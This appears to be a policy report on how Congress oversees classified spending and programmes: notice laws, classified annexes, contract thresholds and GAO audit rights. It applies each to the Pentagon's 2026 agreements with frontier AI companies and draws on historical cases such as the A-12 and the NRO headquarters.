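The intelligence agencies also run controlled access programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* says one way to justify such a programme is to show that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level are not enough. The programmes consist of a few large "control systems" and the compartments within them. According to the report, familiar control systems include SI, for special intelligence, and HCS, for information from human sources.

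Since 2022 an agency has had to notify Congress before it creates a controlled access programme or a new compartment inside one. The notice goes to the intelligence and appropriations committees and to the top Republican and Democrat in each chamber, but not to the armed services committees. The law sets no waiting period after the notice. The director of national intelligence must brief the same committees and leaders on all such programmes at least twice a year, and each agency must send them a yearly list of its active and terminated compartments.

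Congress strengthened these rules in December 2024. Agencies may not spend national intelligence money on a new programme or compartment until they have notified Congress. They must also tell Congress before moving a capability out of a controlled access programme, for instance into a special access programme, unless they face an urgent counterintelligence problem or a reorganisation. Without this rule, an agency could keep the intelligence committees from seeing a capability by reclassifying it.

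Two further laws cover the rest of the government. Section 3348 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* requires yearly reports and a 30-day wait from civilian departments that run special access programmes. Its waiver is also limited, because the department must still give the same committees any information it leaves out of the report. PolicyRisk's *Congressional Oversight of Sensitive Programs Not Covered by Other Provisions of Law* reproduces section 3348a, which is meant to cover whatever the other laws miss, including secret programmes that the president sets up in parts of the government with no reporting duty. Those reports go only to the four party leaders in Congress, and the programme may not spend any money until the leaders have been briefed.

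### Would the AI agreements of May 2026 require a report?

The War Department's 1 May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the purposes of the work as "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations". The table shows how each law applies to work of that description.

| Law | What triggers a notice or report | Who receives it | Do the agreements trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
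| Title 10, section 119 | The Pentagon starts a special access programme | Armed Services and Appropriations committees | Only if the Pentagon gave the work that status |
| Title 10, section 119a | The Pentagon starts a programme under alternative compensatory control measures | Armed Services and Appropriations committees | Only if the Pentagon used those measures |
| Title 50, sections 3091 and 3092 | An agency carries out or plans an intelligence activity | Intelligence committees | Arguably, for some intelligence uses |
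| Title 50, section 3091a | An intelligence agency creates a controlled access programme or compartment | Intelligence and Appropriations committees, four party leaders | Only if an agency creates a compartment for the model |
| Title 50, sections 3348 and 3348a | Another part of the government starts a special access or similar programme | Committees responsible for that department, or four party leaders | No, because both laws exclude the Pentagon |

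The agreements as a whole do not look like a special access programme, because the announcement mentions no extra limits on access and describes a general service for people who already work on classified networks. Typing classified documents into a model on the secret network does not make the model a special access programme, just as it would not make a word processor one.

It is less clear whether the committees would learn of AI models used on the most sensitive systems. Breaking Defense (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", and those may well include networks that hold special access material. If a team inside an existing special access programme starts using a new AI model, the 30-day notice for new programmes does not apply. The committees might or might not see the model mentioned in a description of the programme.

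Customised models make it harder to say when the department must notify the committees. Vincent reported that by September the Pentagon was deploying frontier models tuned for military use, meaning that they had been trained further on selected data. If that data came from a special access programme, the model might reveal some of it to users, so the department would have good reason to restrict access to the model too. Section 119 leaves the department to decide whether the model is a new programme, which requires notice, or part of the old one, which does not.

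Intelligence is the more difficult case. If an agency uses one of the new models to search data about Americans that it has bought from brokers, the search is an intelligence activity, and the agency must keep the intelligence committees informed about it. It must send them a written report in advance only if the change is "significant", which the statute does not define. Section 3092 requires the director of national intelligence to set the standards for these reports.

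An agency could reasonably argue that a model is a tool and that adopting one need not be reported. Agencies change their software constantly, and a committee that received a report on every change would soon stop reading them. Anthropic's concern about purchased data supports the opposite view, because a model can read all the records that an agency never had enough analysts to read. The agency's legal authority stays the same, but the effect on the people in the records is very different. The case for reporting seems stronger when a model reads bulk data on Americans, and the case against seems stronger when it summarises reports that analysts would have read anyway. The intelligence committees do not have to settle the question in general, because section 3092 lets either of them demand the material and the legal reasoning behind a particular use, but they do have to know enough about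 that use to ask.

Reporting rules cover military uses of AI less fully when they fall outside intelligence. If a combatant command uses a model to help choose targets, that may count as a military operation rather than an intelligence activity, so the intelligence committees may not be entitled to a report. The armed services committees would be entitled to one only if the Pentagon had put the work into a special access programme or under alternative compensatory control measures. It is also unclear whether the separate rule on advance notice of large prototype deals applies, because the announcement gives no dollar values and does not identify the legal form of the agreements.

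The reporting laws therefore cover programmes based on how few people may know about them. That is a sensible rule for a stealth aircraft, because extreme secrecy is a sign of importance, but a frontier model may matter most when it is widely available. The Pentagon said in the May announcement that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its unclassified AI platform within five months. If a model spreads across the classified networks in the same way, it will affect far more decisions than most special access programmes do, but section 119 will not cover it because it is so widely available.

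The Pentagon's disclosures to Congress are consistent with this reading. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee and a critic of the agreements, complained that despite earlier requests the department had "provided no details of the breadth or substance of the contracts" beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She does not lead the committee, so the Pentagon could have briefed the committee's leaders without her knowledge. Still, a member of a cleared committee was asking for the basic terms two months after the press release. Under section 119, the committee would have had notice 30 days before the work began.

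### The A-12

Formal notice would not guarantee that the committees received accurate information. The A-12 Avenger II, a stealth attack aircraft that the Navy developed as a special access programme, is a good test of this because it failed in the early years of section 119.

In January 1988, a month after Congress passed section 119, the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The first aircraft was due to fly in June 1990. The statute required the first reports to cover special access programmes that already existed, so the committees were entitled to be told the A-12's milestones and costs from the start.

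On 26 April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney presented a review of the Pentagon's major aircraft programmes to Congress. He supported the A-12 and gave a reassuring account of it, based on the one he had received, but cut the Navy's planned purchase from 858 aircraft to 620. On 1 June the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be delayed again, that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications, and that development costs would exceed the contract ceiling by more than they could absorb.

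The Navy's secretary ordered an inquiry in July. Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, reported in November that the contractors' own cost data had indicated serious problems well before the spring, and that programme managers had passed on overly optimistic reports. A House hearing examined the findings on 10 December. Cheney cancelled the aircraft on 7 January 1991 because nobody could tell him how much it would cost to finish. The government had by then paid the companies more than $2.6 billion, and the two sides fought over the money in court until 2014.

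Secrecy only partly explains this. Beach blamed an "abiding cultural problem" that he did not think was confined to the Navy, and managers of unclassified weapons programs also hide bad news. But few outsiders could challenge the A-12 managers' figures, and the committees relied on numbers that came through the same managers who had misled Cheney.

The 30-day wait would not have helped. Congress added it to section 119 in November 1990, but it took effect only in October 1991, after the A-12's cancellation. Even if it had been in force in 1988, the committees would have learned from it that the A-12 existed, and the problem was not that they were unaware of the program.

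The truth about the A-12 eventually came out because the aircraft had to fly by a certain date and had not been built. AI agreements rarely include such a clear test. A company can deliver a model on time, and officials can count its users, without anyone establishing whether its answers are good enough for the work. A report in the format of section 119 would give the committees the cost and milestones of an AI programme, but not the model's error rate on a military task or how often it had suggested the wrong target.

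### How well the committees do the job

Even accurate reports achieve little if members lack the time, knowledge or motive to use them. Zegart makes this argument in *Eyes on Spies* (2011), which compares intelligence oversight with oversight in other fields. She found that the Senate Intelligence Committee was less active than committees with strong domestic constituencies.

Part of the explanation is that new members need years to learn how the agencies work and cannot study at home, because the papers stay in a secure room. House rules generally limit members to eight years on the intelligence committee, so many leave soon after they become useful. The Senate had a similar limit until 2004. Term limits are meant to stop members from growing too close to the agencies they watch, but Zegart thinks the loss of expertise outweighs the gain in independence.

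Lack of expertise is an even greater problem with AI, since few members arrive knowing how to judge a model's reliability. Congress has built technical knowledge before, through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw US nuclear programmes until the 1970s and came to know its subject very well. But that committee had authority over a single field for three decades, while responsibility for military AI is divided among the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees.

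Zegart's most important point is that overseeing intelligence brings members little electoral reward. They have limited time and tend to spend it on work that voters, donors or organised groups will notice. Few voters ask about intelligence, few interest groups follow it closely, and members cannot boast about secret work. The armed services committees have stronger incentives, because military bases and weapons factories provide jobs in members' districts. A $200 million AI agreement is a Pentagon purchase, but like an intelligence programme it gives members little to gain with voters. It does not support a local shipyard, and members are unlikely to lose an election because a classified model was poorly tested.

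Defenders of the committees reply that good oversight of secret work leaves few public traces. Much of it happens in staff visits, phone calls and closed briefings, or in the classified annexes to spending and defence bills. An agency may also drop a bad idea because it expects the committee to object, which leaves nothing for a researcher to count. This is a fair criticism of any study that measures oversight by public activity, and Grossman and Simon's observation that a private rebuke can deter misconduct supports it. But if so little of the work is visible, the committees' record is almost impossible to check, because an active committee and an idle one can look the same from outside.

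Between 2017 and 2024 Congress repeatedly amended the law that ended the yearly special access reports. The amendments exempted a number of other reports, but not these. In 2024, for example, Congress exempted a report on Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons. Someone without a clearance cannot tell whether the committees let the special access reports lapse because they already receive the same figures with the secret part of the budget, in which case the lapse did no harm, or because they did not notice.

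## Control of secret spending

The Pentagon has to ask Congress for money every year, whether or not the special access reports still arrive. Under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An agency can hide a programme from the public and from most of Congress, but it cannot pay for the programme for long unless someone in Congress votes for the funds. This power works best on expensive programmes with their own budget line. It works less well on frontier AI models, which cost little by military standards and which agencies often buy as part of something larger.

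### How secret money becomes law

The Constitution requires the government to publish a "regular Statement and Account" of its spending. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer tried to use this clause to make the government reveal CIA spending. The Supreme Court ruled that an ordinary taxpayer had no standing to bring the case, which in practice left Congress to decide how much the public learns.

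The government publishes two totals for intelligence spending. The first covers the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and most national intelligence work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) put the fiscal 2027 request at $81.9 billion in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the same programme in fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The second total covers intelligence for the armed forces, for which the Department of War requested $50.0 billion in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. Malay Mail (2026), carrying a report by a Russian state news agency, put the current military intelligence figure at $33.6 billion, which would make the request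 an increase of 49 percent. Together the two requests come to $131.9 billion, excluding secret military programmes that are not intelligence, such as stealth aircraft.

Agencies justify the requests behind each total, item by item, in classified books. Congress then normally passes two kinds of law. Authorisation acts, written by the armed services and intelligence committees, approve programmes and limit their funding. Appropriations acts, written by the appropriations committees, provide the money. Much of this happens in private. The House subcommittee that drafts the defence spending bill held its June 2026 drafting session behind closed doors, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases FY27 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026).

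The secret amounts go into a classified annex, which contains a schedule listing the amount for each activity. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that a short section of the public bill incorporates the schedule by reference, so that it "has the legal status of public law". The president and both appropriations committees receive the annex. Any senator may read it under the committee's rules, but senators can vote on the amounts without having seen them.

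The annexes and reports also contain instructions to agencies, which have less legal force than the amounts. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that instructions in committee reports do not bind an agency unless Congress puts them in the law. Congress still expects agencies to follow them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, an explanation that accompanied the final law, says the language of both chambers' reports "should be complied with" unless the explanation contradicts it. Agencies usually comply because the same committees will write the next year's bill.

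A clause that regularly appears in defence appropriations acts weakens the intelligence committees. The law allows agencies to spend money on intelligence only if Congress has specifically authorised it, but under this clause the intelligence money in those acts counts as authorised until an intelligence authorisation act passes. If the authorisation bill stalls, the agencies can still spend the money, and the committees that know the programmes best lose much of their leverage.

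### Moving money and holding it back

A vote on an amount would mean little if an agency could spend the money on something else. Moving money from one account to another, called a transfer, requires statutory authority, and the yearly defence act caps total transfers. Moving money between programmes within an account, called reprogramming, depends mostly on rules that the appropriations committees write. The Pentagon asks the committees for approval before reprogramming more than certain amounts.

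For these rules, the House Appropriations Committee (2025) defined programmes by the most specific items in the act, the classified annexes, the committee reports and certain budget tables. A secret project with its own entry in the annex therefore counts as a separate programme. But for operation and maintenance, which covers daily running costs, the committee treated each whole account as one programme. *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), the House draft for fiscal 2027, would put about $64 billion in the Pentagon-wide operation and maintenance account. A $200 million software subscription would be about 0.3 percent of that account.

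The same draft, though public, includes money for secret purposes. It sets aside $28,515,000 for "certain classified activities" and lets the defence secretary transfer the money to other operating or research accounts. It also makes up to about $72 million across four accounts available for emergencies and extraordinary expenses, including payments made on a secretary's certification that they are necessary "for confidential military purposes". These sums are small in a budget of over $1 trillion. Most secret spending passes through larger budget lines whose details are in the annex.

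Fencing is the most precise way for the committees to use their control over an agency's money. A fence bars an agency from spending part of its budget until it does something, such as delivering an overdue report. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats, along with other overdue material. Committees can use a fence without going to court, and without affecting the programme if they fence money that the agency's leaders will miss. Fencing works less well if the leaders can do without the money, or if the committee does not know which document to demand.

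Withholding part of the money for the AI agreements until officials comply would have little effect. The Pentagon had committed roughly $2 million to OpenAI's agreement, so holding back a quarter would withhold only about $500,000. Congress would do better to withhold part of the budget of the office that signs the agreements. The 2026 intelligence bill contains eleven sections on AI, which order reviews, reports, research and new policies and ban certain models. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's account, none of these sections withholds money until officials comply.

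### The Manhattan Project

During the Second World War, a few legislators approved the secret programme to build the atomic bomb, on which the United States spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. The early money came from funds under President Roosevelt's control and from broad Army accounts with headings that did not mention the bomb, such as "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production".

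By early 1944 the Manhattan Project needed so much money that officials no longer wanted to take it without telling anyone in Congress. In February, War Secretary Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and the government's leading science administrator, Vannevar Bush, told the House speaker and the two party leaders in the House about the bomb. Four senators were briefed in June. The seven legislators helped get the money through Congress, and their colleagues voted for it without knowing its purpose.

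Other members noticed that something large was under way. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, asked about the huge plant being built at Hanford, Washington, but dropped the inquiry at Stimson's request. Truman learned the full story only after becoming president in April 1945. Representative Albert Engel, a member of the House Appropriations Committee, objected to voting for such sums without an explanation. In May 1945 the War Department took Engel and four other committee members to see the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

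The congressional leaders who were told about the Manhattan Project had to take officials' word for almost everything, and they had no expert staff who could have told them if the money was being wasted. Defenders of tight secrecy can fairly point out that the secret stayed out of the press and the project succeeded. Truman and Engel asked questions because the project needed factories, land and more than 100,000 workers. An agency can start using an AI model for secret work without building anything that a member of Congress might notice.

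### The spy satellite agency's headquarters

The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs American spy satellites, was an official secret until September 1992. In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee announced that the agency was building a headquarters of about a million square feet near Dulles airport in Virginia, which could cost up to $350 million. They complained that officials had never properly told the committee about the project.

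The agency answered that the costs were in the budget papers that Congress had approved. A joint inquiry by the CIA and the Pentagon found no intention to deceive, but concluded that the agency had broken with normal budgeting practice by spreading the building's costs through its existing budget instead of presenting it as a new project. As a result, the committee had voted for the building for several years without recognising it. Whether or not anyone meant to hide the project, including its costs in larger budget lines concealed it even from people with full clearances and the right documents.

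A year later, in September 1995, early reports revealed that the agency had also accumulated a surplus of more than $1 billion. Satellites take years to build, so it had asked for funds well before it needed them and kept what it did not spend. In February 1996 the CIA's director, John Deutch, removed the satellite agency's director and deputy director. That May *The New York Times* reported that the true surplus was about $4 billion, nearly twice what Congress had been told.

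Committees could have caught the surplus earlier by comparing appropriations with the agency's actual spending. The same comparison can mislead them about AI agreements, because a programme that spends little may look small even when thousands of people are using the model.

### Bribery inside the committees

The first two cases concern officials who told Congress too little. In the third, a member of Congress abused the secrecy. Randy Cunningham, a California Republican, sat on both the House Intelligence Committee and the House subcommittee that writes the defence spending bill. In November 2005 he pleaded guilty to taking at least $2.4 million in bribes. One of the people who bribed him was Mitchell Wade, whose company MZM had won more than $150 million in government contracts since 2002.

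Some of the contractors' money came from earmarks, items that a legislator adds to a bill for a particular project, and Cunningham put some of these in the classified annexes. Prosecutors produced a sheet of congressional stationery on which he had written a price list. It set a price of a $140,000 boat for the first $16 million in contracts and $50,000 for each further million, falling to $25,000 once the total passed $20 million. An outside lawyer hired by the House Intelligence Committee to investigate found that the committee's staff had doubted the value of some of the projects but had often given way under pressure from Cunningham.

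The bribery came to light in 2005, when a reporter at *The San Diego Union-Tribune* noticed from a public property record that Wade had bought Cunningham's house for $1,675,000 and resold it at a loss of $700,000. Nobody outside the committees could have seen the earmarks in the annexes.

In 2007 Congress began requiring members to attach their names to the earmarks they sponsor. For earmarks in a classified annex, a Senate rule requires the committee to publish a general description, the amount and the sponsor's name, as far as security allows. This safeguard is sensible for AI spending too, because a company seeking contracts might target the few cleared members who know which models the agencies are considering and can add money to a bill that outsiders never read.

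### Which AI deals fall below the thresholds

Congress can also tie its controls to the size of a deal. Under section 4022 of Title 10, the law on prototype OTAs, deals with higher expected costs need approval from more senior officials and, above a certain amount, notice to the defence committees. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 did not change the thresholds, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, which summarises a later edition of the code. The table applies them to the AI agreements and to some invented deals.

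| Deal | Expected cost | Who must approve in writing | Notice to the defence committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 2025 AI prototype agreements | $200 million | Head of the purchasing office, or the agency director at DARPA and two other agencies | None |
| All four 2025 AI agreements | 4 × $200 million = $800 million | The same official, separately for each | None |
| One prototype agreement covering the same work by all four companies | $800 million | The department's or service's top purchasing official | At least 30 days before |
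| A prototype at the limit | $500 million | Head of the purchasing office | None |
| Follow-on production at the limit | $100 million | No special finding | None |
| Larger follow-on production | $400 million | A senior acquisition or research official | When the department makes the award |

The Pentagon could thus spend $600 million with one company without notifying the committees under this law, by awarding a $500 million prototype and then $100 million of production. It may be able to spend more, because since December 2024 the U.S. Code has allowed the department to split a follow-on deal into several awards, and the threshold applies to each transaction. Five production awards of $100 million each would add $500 million without triggering notice. Officials who split a deal only to avoid telling Congress would risk a backlash if the committees found out, but there can be ordinary reasons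 for separate awards, such as buying for different military services.

Congress itself has loosened these controls. Until December 2022, on a natural reading of the text, the thresholds counted a prototype and its follow-on production together. A $200 million prototype with an expected $400 million of production would have counted as $600 million and required 30 days' notice before the prototype began. Today the committees would hear of such a programme only when the department awarded the production deal, when the department's staff would already depend on the product. In December 2024, six months before OpenAI's award, Congress also lowered the rank of the officials who must approve prototypes above $100 million.

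High thresholds are reasonable for advance notice, since waiting 30 days for every prototype would defeat the purpose of a fast buying process. But Congress sets a much lower threshold for prize competitions. When the Pentagon uses one to award a contract or other agreement worth more than $20 million, it must notify the defence committees within 15 days, according to the copy of the law on CustomsMobile. The notice comes after the award, so it doesn't delay the purchase. The same rule for AI prototypes would have covered all four.

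### A $200 million agreement worth $2 million

The Pentagon announced a ceiling of $200 million for its agreement with OpenAI, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal purchasing record, lists the potential value of the whole agreement as $1,999,999. An amendment had raised that value by one dollar and extended the work to June 2027.

A congressional aide who searched the records for AI deals worth more than $100 million would therefore miss the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI. The aide might also search under the wrong location, because the Pentagon's announcement said OpenAI would do most of the work around Washington, while the record gives Las Vegas as the place of performance. As a result, HigherGov lists Nevada's two senators and a Nevada representative as the legislators concerned.

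A senior contracting official had to approve the agreement in writing if the department used the announced $200 million ceiling as its expected cost. The figure in the record was far too small to require even that approval. The ceiling seems the more natural figure to use, since the law counts all options, but the department makes the estimate.

Despite the small sum, the agreement could lead to a large purchase. The record lists the award as competed, so OpenAI needs only to complete the prototype successfully to qualify for a production deal without further competition.

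### Token prices and bundled models

Some companies have offered AI to the government for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main list of approved products, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Within weeks OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's use for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. xAI followed in September with an offer of 42 cents for 18 months. These offers were for ordinary government work, not classified networks, but a company could price a classified product the same way.

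A threshold based on price cannot catch a $1 contract. Congress also limits what an agency can do partly by limiting its budget, and nominal prices weaken that control. Federal law bars agencies from accepting most voluntary services, partly so that they cannot get around those budget limits. An agency that pays $1 under a contract is not formally accepting a gift, but it still gains a capability that Congress never decided to fund.

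The companies clearly hope that agencies will renew at a higher price. Meanwhile, taxpayers get useful software cheaply, and the committees can examine the real cost when the introductory period ends. But by then the agency will have trained its staff on the product, and refusing the money will mean taking away a tool they use every day. A simple remedy would be to word a notice rule for AI like the prize rule, whose $20 million trigger depends on an agreement's "fair market value" instead of the price paid.

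The government gets other models through another company's contract. FedScoop reported that AI companies had sold through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services while they waited for their own security accreditation. The military used Claude in classified work through Palantir, whose Maven contract had a ceiling of almost $1.3 billion by May 2025. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, has a ceiling of $9 billion. A committee that examines either contract sees a data system or a cloud service, and the model's fee may be a small item that the supplier does not list separately. The supplier can also replace one model with another without changing the price.

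Money for an AI model can be in an approved budget without being labeled clearly enough for Congress to know what it is buying. The Senate Intelligence Committee had this problem with the National Reconnaissance Office's headquarters. Congress could require the Pentagon to list each frontier model in its classified budget papers, whatever it costs, along with the contract that supplies it and the networks it runs on. The list would need frequent updating, but it would be short, since only a few companies make such models.

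### Money outside the yearly bills

Congress also funds the Pentagon outside the yearly bills. In 2025 it gave the department about $150 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by a simple majority. That money included $250 million to expand Cyber Command's AI work and $450 million to apply autonomy and AI to naval shipbuilding. For fiscal 2027 the White House (2026) requested $1.1 trillion through the yearly bills and another $350 billion through reconciliation.

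Reconciliation makes it harder for Congress to attach conditions to spending. A Senate rule lets any senator object to provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental to their policy purpose, and it takes 60 votes to keep them. A requirement that the Pentagon report on an AI model before using it would be vulnerable to this objection. Reconciliation laws therefore tend to provide a sum and a one-line purpose, without the detailed instructions that accompany an annual spending bill.

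Emergency requests can also weaken oversight of secret spending. The Congressional Research Service notes that, according to Pentagon officials, a special request for the war with Iran could include weapons already in the department's fiscal 2027 budget. A programme that appears in two requests is harder to follow, and members of Congress are reluctant to delay money for troops in combat.

Congress does not always pass even the yearly spending bills. In fiscal 2025 the military operated for a full year under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Such a resolution mainly extends existing funding and lacks the committees' usual detailed guidance. OpenAI's first $1,999,998 came from that year's research money.

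When the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its defence bill on 16 November, it objected to the reliance on one-time money. It complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after the law passed, and that the fiscal 2027 request moved core programmes out of the yearly budget. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defence subcommittee, argued that deterrence was "bigger than one-time surges of cash". The committee's main concern is stable funding for weapons, but its solution would also help oversight. According to the committee's *Defense, 2027*, it moved nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the yearly bill, where appropriators can examine the programmes again next year.

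### AI in the fiscal 2027 spending bills

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft defence bill more than six weeks after fiscal 2027 began. *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) carries a notice that it is for use "in preparation for markup", the session at which members amend and vote on a bill.

The bill totals about $1.07 trillion, within $26 million of the president's request, but the committee says it added almost $92 billion for priorities such as munitions and drones. Appropriators control spending by moving money between items, even when they barely change the total. The committee's summary lists an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, a Pentagon body that develops drones, to bring more of its work into the yearly budget. The committee spread this money across the military services, so anyone tracking it will have to check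 several accounts.

The explanatory statement also addresses a more ordinary weakness of budget control: late figures. The committee acknowledges "modest improvement" in how promptly the executive branch sends budget details, and adds several reporting requirements to speed them up. In one case, the Pentagon requested authority for long-term munitions contracts in a correction issued months after the budget. Given such delays, the committee can hardly count on prompt information about AI models, which the department replaces several times a year.

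House Appropriations Committee Democrats say the House bill would let Hegseth cut $1 billion from anywhere in the department, without consulting Congress, on the assumption that AI tools will produce savings. This is the minority party's description, and appropriators of both parties have long assumed savings to make their totals fit. Still, the provision would set a figure for AI's expected savings, while the public has no comparable figure for its costs. Congress would also give up some control over which programmes lose money.

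The Republican majority on the House Appropriations Committee presents the bill as support for the president's AI policy. In its summary, it says the bill advances Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. In *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, it also lists the Democratic amendments it rejected, including some that it says would have "stifled AI innovation" and others that would have limited the defence secretary's travel.

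The House draft contains a stricter control on money for training and equipping forces that fight the Islamic State. The Pentagon must give the defence committees written details at least 15 days before it commits any of the fund's $303 million, however small the amount. A similar rule would have given the committees notice of OpenAI's first $2 million. It would be too slow for routine software purchases, but Congress could limit it to the first use of a new frontier model on a classified network.

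## Audits by the Government Accountability Office

Committees that fund a secret programme mostly work from figures the agency gives them. They can also ask GAO, Congress's audit office, to check the contracts and accounts behind those figures. GAO has enough staff to do this, with more employees cleared for the most sensitive intelligence than both intelligence committees employ in total (McClanahan, 2023, *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*). McClanahan runs National Security Counselors, a law firm that wants Congress to confirm GAO's power over the spy agencies.

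In 2026 GAO published two reports on military AI. They reveal a good deal about how the Pentagon buys and manages AI, but neither audits the agreements with the frontier AI companies. If a committee asked, GAO could probably audit the agreements covering much of the Pentagon's own use of the companies' models. Such an audit would be harder at the CIA, and GAO might wait a long time for documents from either agency.

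### The right to see records

The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires every federal agency to give GAO the information it needs about the agency's activities and finances, and lets auditors inspect the agency's records, including classified ones. GAO must protect a record as strictly as the agency that supplied it, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks as that agency's employees.

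GAO can start a review on its own initiative, and it must carry one out if either chamber orders it or a committee responsible for the programme asks. By custom, it treats a request from a committee's senior minority member like one from the chair, so the minority party can start an inquiry even though it cannot issue subpoenas. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, requested the April 2026 report on AI purchases.

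If an agency withholds a record for too long, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can send a written demand to the agency head, who then has 20 days to describe the record and explain why the agency is withholding it. If GAO still does not get the record, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the president and Congress, wait another 20 days and sue. The president or the White House budget director can prevent the lawsuit by personally certifying that the record falls into a protected category, such as internal deliberations, and that releasing it could substantially impair the government's work.

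GAO's best-known lawsuit for records, *Walker v. Cheney*, failed. GAO sued in 2002 for papers from the energy policy group that Vice President Dick Cheney had led. It argued in its brief that the Comptroller General was enforcing a right that Congress had granted by statute. The judge dismissed the case that December, holding that the Comptroller General had suffered no injury that a court could remedy, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress explicitly authorised GAO to sue and told the courts to recognise that authority. This strengthens GAO's position, though a judge could still decide that the Constitution requires more than authorisation by Congress.

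GAO usually negotiates for access to records, and for most records this works. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) counted 741 GAO reviews of the department between October 2021 and August 2024. GAO named only five reviews with serious delays. The inspector general examined three of them, in which the Pentagon took between 10 and 23 months to hand over highly sensitive documents such as nuclear guidance and operation plans.

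Much of the delay was bureaucratic. In a review of the military's policies on the law of war, the first official responsible for GAO's request took five months to send it to the office that had to approve it. A second official needed another month to work out how to do so. The approving office then took six months to make a decision that Pentagon rules require within 21 days. GAO did not send a formal 20-day demand in any of the three reviews.

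The GAO has reason to be patient with the Pentagon, since it has to deal with the department hundreds of times. The same patience would weaken an audit of frontier AI, because the department replaces its models several times a year. After 23 months, the auditors could be reading about models the military no longer used.

GAO has less power over intelligence records. It may not sue or issue a subpoena for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2001 testimony, GAO maintained that its right to records covers every agency, including the CIA, but acknowledged that it could not go to court over records of this kind. *Public Law 96-226* (1980), which dealt with GAO's access to confidential spending, also let the CIA director continue to account for some money with only a signed certificate.

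### The clause that opens a company's records

To audit an AI agreement, GAO might need the company's records, for instance to check what work its engineers did for the military. GAO can subpoena a company only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see. Other transaction agreements, which fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules, therefore need a clause that gives GAO this right. Under section 4022 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a prototype agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million must let the Comptroller General examine the records of the company and any other participant.

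The same section exempts companies that signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, including some of the newcomers that these agreements are supposed to attract. The head of the purchasing office can also waive the clause in the public interest after notifying Congress and GAO of the reasons. GAO's right to the records ends three years after the final payment.

The $5 million threshold raises the same problem as the thresholds for notifying Congress. OpenAI's announced ceiling is clearly high enough to require the clause, but the value of just under $2 million in the purchasing record is not. If the Pentagon relied on the recorded value, GAO may have no right to OpenAI's papers that it could enforce with a subpoena. A committee could settle the question by asking to see the clause.

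### Directive 114 and the intelligence agencies

For decades the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department resisted GAO audits of intelligence work. In 1988 GAO was studying whether US foreign policy took enough account of crimes by senior foreign officials. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded that GAO had no authority for the study, and that Congress could obtain secret intelligence from the executive branch only through reports to the intelligence committees.

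Officials have defined intelligence activities broadly when arguing that GAO cannot review them. In 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment on GAO's recommendations about how agencies share sensitive but unclassified information, because it considered intelligence activities outside GAO's remit. POGO's *The Director of National Intelligence is "beyond the GAO's purview"* quotes GAO's reply that it found nothing in the law making the intelligence committees the only route for oversight, and that the office's view of what counts as intelligence would put even government-wide information sharing off limits to GAO.

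In 2010 the House voted to confirm GAO's authority, and the White House budget director threatened a veto. Under the compromise, codified as *Information Access by the Comptroller General of the United States*, Congress had one party to the dispute, the director of national intelligence, write a directive on GAO's access in consultation with the Comptroller General. The directive had to be consistent with both GAO's statutes and the National Security Act, which the two sides had interpreted differently.

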